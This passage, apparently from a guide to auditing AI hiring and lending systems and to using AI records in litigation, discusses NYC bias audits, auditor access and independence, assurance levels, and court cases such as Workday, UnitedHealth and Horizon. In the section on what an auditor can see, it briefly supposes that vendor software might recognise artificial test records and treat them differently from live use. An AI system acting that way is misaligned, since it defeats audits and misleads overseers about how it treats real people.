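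Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 36% of women (72 of 200), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not give their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would be 72/300 = 24% and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 100 were women and the tool selected every one, the ratio would be 1.43.

On this extreme assumption, the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The 28% figure is more realistic, but people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do, so neither assumption establishes the true share.

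Some audits did not examine real applicants. The law allows test data when there isn't enough historical data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which almost guarantees a ratio near 1 however the tool scores real people. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so a company could rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

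Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) write from the auditors' perspective in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Their firm built software to run the tests that the law requires, and they also list data reliability and the choice of metrics among the difficulties.

### The state comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the city's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review found enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department handled complaints poorly and carried out inaccurate compliance reviews.

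The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17, according to Langley. If they were right, the city's reviewers missed nearly all of the problems, and a reader who saw only the city's result would have thought that 31 of the 32 companies were complying. A low error count can mean that the system is sound or that the reviewers missed errors, and the only way to tell is to have someone else check their work.

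Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, and they advise employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Both work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and would benefit if employers took that advice.

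### What an auditor can see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules prescribe the ratio but not how the auditor gets access to the tool, what other evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Access was an obstacle from the start because most employers rent their tools and, as Wright and colleagues note, neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the vendor's software or training data.

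An auditor with access only to a system's outputs can still learn a lot. For example, the auditor can change the names on bank statements and check whether the lender's language model extracts different incomes.

An auditor can't tell from outputs alone whether the tested system is the one applicants face. A vendor might provide a test account with a newer prompt, or its software might recognise artificial records and treat them differently. To rule this out, the auditor needs logs from live use, the prompts and code, and a way to match the tested version to the live one. The auditor also needs internal records to answer questions about authority, such as who approved a cut-off, because test results don't contain that information.

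*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors of companies developing the most advanced models have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, in proportion to the scope of the audit. Companies reasonably worry about leaks. The proposal would let a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or have an AI system summarise what they may not read. Auditors would have to trust the summary, so this option suits background material better than the evidence for a main finding.

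The lender could ask for much less. Its auditor mainly needs the full decision log, the posting firm's delivery list, the stored bank statements and permission to run its own tests on the live configuration. The lender should include that permission in its contract with any vendor before it needs an audit.

### Who pays the auditor

Under the New York law, an auditor must have no financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, other than the audit fee. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. Wright and colleagues cite studies of air pollution that found systematic evidence that regulated companies and third-party auditors reported false data. They couldn't tell whether anything similar was happening in New York.

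Audit results can mislead even when no one lies, because a company can hire several auditors and show only the best report. Suppose an honest auditor has a 30% chance of missing a certain fault. If three such auditors work independently, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A reader therefore needs to know whether the company began any other audits and what happened to them.

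Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, standardise their contracts to prevent this kind of shopping, and impose waiting periods on people moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients. For instance, a regulator could collect a fee from every company and assign the auditors itself. That would remove most of the pressure, but the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well, and New York's department struggled even to review published summaries.

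The lender can't change who pays, but it can reduce its influence over the audit. The board, not the head of lending, can appoint the firm for three years at a fixed fee. The firm should choose its own sample and not sell the lender advice on the same system. The contract can require the lender to give regulators the full report, whatever its findings.

### When a weak audit helps a weak system

An audit can make things worse if it leads people to trust a system more than the evidence justifies, which critics call "audit washing". Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured that its features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where race or sex was missing for the vast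 majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit by that firm with a failing result.

A certificate for a management system can mislead in the same way, even if everything it states is true. If the lender printed "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its refusal letters, applicants would reasonably think someone had checked whether the system treats people correctly. Some would then not challenge a wrong income figure.

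The law's defenders can reply that outsiders had almost no figures on these tools before 2023. Now they have 116 audits, about half of which contain a ratio that deserves an explanation. Many of the faults are easy to correct. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection, a standard format with the tool's version number, and a ban on overwriting old reports. These changes would cost little, and abandoning compulsory audits because the first version lacked them would be a mistake. The employer's freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply would be harder to fix. Until a regulator can inspect the tools that employers leave out, nobody will know whether the published audits are typical.

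### Graded levels of assurance

One response to overtrust is to label each audit with the confidence it supports. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for companies whose models are at most about a year behind the best. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. The proposal describes this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for all such developers. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. The proposal recommends that the leading developers reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

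The terms "limited" and "reasonable" assurance leave it vague whether the auditor tested for a dishonest client. An accounting firm could reach reasonable assurance that the lender's logged scores match its cut-offs while assuming that the logs are genuine. On the proposed scale, that assumption would lower the level, so a reader would know that the firm hadn't tested for dishonesty.

A company might also advertise "Level 1" to customers who don't know that there are three levels above it. The proposal would address this by accrediting auditors and creating a body that audits them and can withdraw their accreditation. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to want the accrediting body to be independent of those organisations too, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

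The most useful idea for an ordinary deployer is probably that audit findings should expire. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as software changes, so each should include the conditions under which it holds. The lender's auditor could list the scoring model's version, the cut-offs and the hash of each approved prompt. Software would compare this list with the live configuration every night and mark the findings affected by any mismatch as out of date.

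If the lender edits the income prompt every month, a yearly test of income extraction would be out of date for 11 months. The firm would do better to write an automatic test that runs on 400 old statements after every edit, and to review the results each quarter. The approval process changes more slowly, so the firm can check it at the annual visit.

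## Using AI records in disputes and litigation

A legal dispute often begins with one person, unlike an audit, which covers months of decisions. On March 3, 2027, the hypothetical lender declines an applicant with p = 0.24, based on an income of $2,850 a month. In April the applicant complains that the language model left out a regular $550 transfer that was wages, not a gift. On May 20 a lawyer writes to threaten a lawsuit.

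### Stopping the deletion

In US federal courts, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if nobody has filed one. The April complaint might not trigger that duty, but the lawyer's letter clearly does. The legal department should then issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting anything relevant.

If the lender normally deletes bank statements after 90 days, the applicant's will disappear on June 1, twelve days after the letter. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a company loses electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the evidence can't be replaced, a court can order whatever is needed to cure the harm to the other side. The court can tell a jury to assume the lost evidence was unfavorable to the company, or decide the case against the company because of the loss, only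 if the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A careless lender would therefore avoid the heaviest penalties, but it would still have lost the document that shows how the bank labelled the transfer.

The hold should also cover the configuration and the approvals behind it. The lender should keep a copy of the configuration that staff can run, but it can still replace a faulty prompt in the live system. If a supplier holds some of the logs, the lender has to write to it the same day, because the supplier is still deleting records on its own schedule.

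The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply to data that a company needs to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. This exception covers the applicant's statement and probably a set of comparable cases, but not every statement the lender has received.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The best-known conflict between a legal hold and a deletion schedule arose in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI. OpenAI normally erased a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it. On May 13, 2025, a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the evidence.

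OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people uninvolved in the case, but the district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data ended on September 26, 2025, though it still had to keep what it had already saved.

The dispute then moved from keeping the logs to handing them over. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had said that 99.99% of them were irrelevant. Even if that was correct, the remaining 0.01% would be 2,000 conversations, enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced articles.

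The first order was much broader than necessary. A random sample of deleted conversations would have answered the publishers' question with far less intrusion. A company facing such a request should offer a sample early, before a judge orders it to keep everything, and explain how it will draw the sample.

### Establishing the facts

With its records safe, the lender can find out whether the $550 mattered. Suppose staff rerun the scoring model with an income of $3,400 and p falls to 0.17. The system should then have sent the case to a person. The lender assumes approval rates at which its reviewers would approve about 72% of applicants with that score (0.8 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.17), so the applicant lost a good chance of a loan. The lender should reopen the application immediately, because it owes the applicant a review anyway, and the review costs $60 and may end the dispute.

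In *Mobley v. Workday*, the parties disagree about whether Workday's software scored most of the plaintiffs at all. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform of Workday, a business software company, and alleges that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability. In May 2025 the court provisionally let other older applicants join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that Workday could contest that decision after the parties exchanged evidence.

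On November 10, 2026, Workday asked a judge to block a class action over its AI hiring features. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 15,000 people have joined, and each must show that the features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Each employer decides whether to switch the features on, and among the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had done so and nearly 500 had not. Workday adds that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched the features on.

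That last argument is weak. If the software raised an employer's rejection rate from 90% to 95%, nearly every applicant would report a rejection either way, and only the employers' logs could show the difference. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contains no ages. The judge will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

The plaintiffs have won on some legal questions. MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026) reports that in June the judge let claims under California law proceed even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools there. The plaintiffs have also caused some of their own problems. In a January 2026 order, reproduced on Justia, the court found that their lawyers appeared to have left whole volumes of documents unopened for months after receiving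 them.

### When an internal test is privileged

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice. It doesn't normally protect the underlying facts. If a lender emails its lawyer that it used an income of $2,850, it can withhold the email but not the figure.

Workday's tests of its own software for bias are harder to classify. The plaintiffs asked for the data, code and results, arguing that these were technical work that didn't become privileged just because a lawyer was involved. On May 29, 2026, the magistrate judge disagreed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday had shown that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice and not business, and that no regulator had received the material. Workday claimed privilege over the lawyers' selection,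 which could reveal how they were thinking about the case, but not over raw data about applicants.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public fact sheet. The judge held that mentioning the tests outside court wasn't enough to waive it. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, an analysis by the law firm Houston Harbaugh, warns that Workday would risk losing the privilege if it used favourable results to defend itself. The district judge upheld the ruling on June 24, but it doesn't bind other courts.

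Judges have been less willing to protect conversations with AI tools. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts Workday's success with two failures. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a New York federal court refused to protect 31 documents that a criminal defendant had created with the consumer version of Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and the defendant had used it without instructions from one. In the OpenAI copyright litigation, another judge treated a spreadsheet of prompts and answers as a business document, although a party claimed they reflected requests for legal advice.

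The law isn't settled, though. In the same month as *Heppner*, a federal court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a plaintiff without a lawyer in an employment case. The court relied on a separate rule for work done in preparation for litigation. The lender's staff should still assume that if they paste the complaint into a public chatbot and ask whether the company is liable, the applicant's lawyer may read the answer.

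### The cost of sending every test through lawyers

Houston Harbaugh advises companies to put lawyers in charge of bias tests they want to keep confidential, as do Maatman and colleagues. Both firms defend employers, and their advice is sensible for an employer that expects to be sued, but it would do a lot of damage as a general policy for AI assessments.

Workday kept the privilege partly by restricting access to the tests to people who needed them for legal advice. Suppose the lender runs its income test the same way and finds that the language model misreads 10% of statements from people with irregular earnings. The engineers who could correct the prompt can't see which statements the model misread. Lawyers could tell them to fix "irregular income" without sharing the results, but the fix would probably be worse, and the audit trail wouldn't show why the change was made.

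The lender also couldn't show the results to its internal auditor, a regulator or a court without risking the privilege. If the test had gone well, the lender might then pay for a second, ordinary test to prove the same thing. Houston Harbaugh's advice to separate legal tests from compliance tests in effect means running both. The findings may not stay secret either, because an opponent who gets the raw data can run a new test.

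The lender should therefore treat routine tests as ordinary business records and expect to disclose them. Lawyers can use a separate, privileged analysis for legal questions, such as whether a 10% error rate breaks discrimination law and which past cases to reopen. The lender has to decide which kind of analysis it is running before it starts, since adding a lawyer's name afterwards is unlikely to make a routine test privileged.

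### What courts have ordered companies to disclose

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used it instead of doctors to cut off coverage. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the company says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions.

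Federal law blocked several of the claims, but the breach of contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) connects that promise to the scope of the evidence the court allowed. The lender should check its own wording for the same reason. If its website says that a loan officer considers every application, the records of 7,500 applications a month will contradict that claim.

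The table lists the main rulings from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) and from the Workday case.

| Evidence requested | Ordered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, its goals, approval and use; its developers' names | Yes | The tool is at the centre of the claims |
| Papers and members of UnitedHealth's AI Review Board | Yes | They concern oversight of the tool |
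| Records from 2017, two years before the tool | Yes | They may show what the tool changed |
| Performance and discipline records of staff who recommend care | Yes, in part | They bear directly on how staff decided |
| nH Predict's source code, data, rules and medical guidelines | No | Not relevant to a contract claim |
| Internal investigations into other AI tools | No | Too broad |
| Workday's bias tests | No | Privileged |
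| Applicant data held for Workday's customers | No | Workday doesn't control it |
| Workday's official reports on its own workforce | Yes | Workday uses the same tools itself |

Plaintiffs got the governance records but not the code. This was partly because of the type of claim, and a court might well order a company to disclose its code in a case about how the software treats different groups. But the result means that committee minutes, approvals and staff targets are at least as likely to end up in court as anything an engineer writes.

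Staff records can show whether people were free to disagree with the tool. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes internal documents that set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If this account is accurate, the documents are stronger evidence about the quality of human review than a policy that clinicians decide.

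Potter also traces the often-quoted claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. The overall error rate is probably lower than 90%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but many patients may have been too ill to try. Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen denials would give a far better estimate, if the files still exist.

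Finding old records takes time. The court gave UnitedHealth 21 days to produce records, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that the company needed another month, partly because some were nearly nine years old. The case was still at the evidence stage in September, when the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its defence and moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to October 14.

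The Workday case involves a dispute over who controls the files. A US court can order a company to produce only what it possesses or controls. Under Workday's contract, quoted in CDF Labor Law (2026), each customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content. The magistrate judge concluded that Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand, but some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. If a deployer's vendor has a similar contract, the subpoena will come to the deployer, which needs to be able to export its applicants' data and its own settings.

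### Proving that the records are right

The records must also be admissible as evidence. Under US rules, courts generally admit records that a business makes routinely at the time of an event, unless something suggests they are untrustworthy. A qualified person can certify in writing how the system produced the records. They can also use a hash to prove that a copy matches the original, but this doesn't prove that the original was correct.

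What the lender has to prove depends on how it uses the record. If it offers p = 0.24 to show that the system declined the application under its own rules, it only has to prove that the model returned that number. If it uses the score as evidence that the applicant really was a bad risk, it is relying on the score as it would on an expert's opinion, except that nobody can cross-examine the model.

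The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 addresses the second use. If a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert, and the same opinion from a human would count as expert testimony, the evidence would have to meet Rule 702's standard for experts, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The proposed rule exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. To offer its score without an expert, the lender would have to show the calibration tests and explain whether they included people with this applicant's type of income.

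The rule isn't in force. The federal judiciary published it for comment in August 2025, and comments closed in February 2026. Favro wrote later in 2026 that the judiciary was still considering changes to deal with AI evidence. Amendments need approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block them, so the rule could take effect on December 1, 2027 at the earliest. Some critics fear that it would encourage parties to offer machine output without an expert. Courts can demand proof of reliability under the existing rules, so the lender should prepare that proof whether or not the proposal is adopted.

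### The Post Office Horizon scandal

British courts skipped this step in the Horizon cases. Between 1999 and 2015, they convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Many went to prison or lost their homes.

Until 1999, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless there was evidence that it hadn't. A sub-postmaster had almost no way of getting such evidence. Fujitsu, which built Horizon, kept a log of known errors, but the Post Office resisted disclosing it in the civil case that exposed the problem. Fujitsu also held detailed audit data on branch transactions, but the Post Office often prosecuted people without obtaining it.

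In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. An entry under a sub-postmaster's name therefore did not prove that the sub-postmaster had made it. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly.

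The presumption fails even for a system that is usually right, because its errors are overrepresented in disputes. If software wrongly reports a shortfall in 0.1% of the monthly accounts from 10,000 branches, it produces ten false shortfalls a month. With ten real thefts in the same month, half of the people under suspicion would be innocent.

The lender has the same problem with complaints. It can't answer the applicant by saying that the language model reads 97% of incomes correctly, because people whose income it misread are more likely to complain. It has to check this applicant's statement. It should also keep its own list of known errors, search it whenever someone disputes a decision, and give the relevant entries to the other side.

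### The EU's new product liability rules

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law for products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly covers software and AI systems.

The directive won't help the declined applicant, though. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. A lost loan is a purely financial loss, and neither financial loss nor discrimination is enough by itself to claim compensation under the directive.

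The medical example from earlier is different. Suppose an EU hospital uses AI software to draft follow-up plans, the software leaves out an abnormal scan, and the patient's cancer goes untreated for months. The patient can sue the software's manufacturer. Normally the patient has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but a patient can't inspect the software. The directive deals with this in stages:

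1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, and it can require the evidence in a form that people can understand.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
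4. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

The patient still has to prove the harm. If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causation or both once the patient shows that they are likely.

A manufacturer with sparse logs may avoid the presumption of defect for failing to disclose evidence by answering that it can't disclose what it never recorded. But a court can also presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety requirements that guard against the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The directive's recitals give the example of a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation. Once the AI Act's logging duties begin, missing logs could themselves lead a court to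 presume a defect.

With full logs, the manufacturer could show that the draft mentioned the scan and that the clinician deleted the line. The same logs might instead prove the patient's case. Either side would need the logs to still exist when the claim is made. The directive generally allows claims for ten years after a product reaches the market, and up to 25 years when an injury is slow to appear, but the AI Act only requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A manufacturer that deletes everything after six months could be unable to defend itself against claims made in most of that ten-year period.

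### Thin logs and full logs

Suppose a lawyer finds out about the lender's prompt change, which raised automatic declines for five days. The lender declined 475 people during those days. If it kept full logs, it can rerun their applications under the old prompt and find, say, 110 who would not have been automatically declined. Offering each of them a new review and $1,000 would cost $110,000 plus the reviews. With thin logs, the lender can't tell which applicants were affected. It could make the same offer to all 475, for $475,000 plus the reviews, or refuse and have to argue with people whose claims it can't check.

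Full logs can also hurt the lender in court. They might contain an engineer's warning about freelancers that nobody acted on. They would also make it easier for the 110 to sue together, because the lender couldn't argue, as Workday does, that nobody can tell whom the software affected. Rule 37(e) penalizes companies for losing records but not for deciding never to create them, so a company that logs very little may sometimes do better in a US court than one that logs everything.

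Keeping no records can help a company in a dispute, but not where a statute requires the records or shifts the burden of proof. It also helps companies most when their systems often go wrong. The lender expects to be right about most of its 10,000 decisions a month, and without records it would have nothing on file to defend any of them, including the correct ones.
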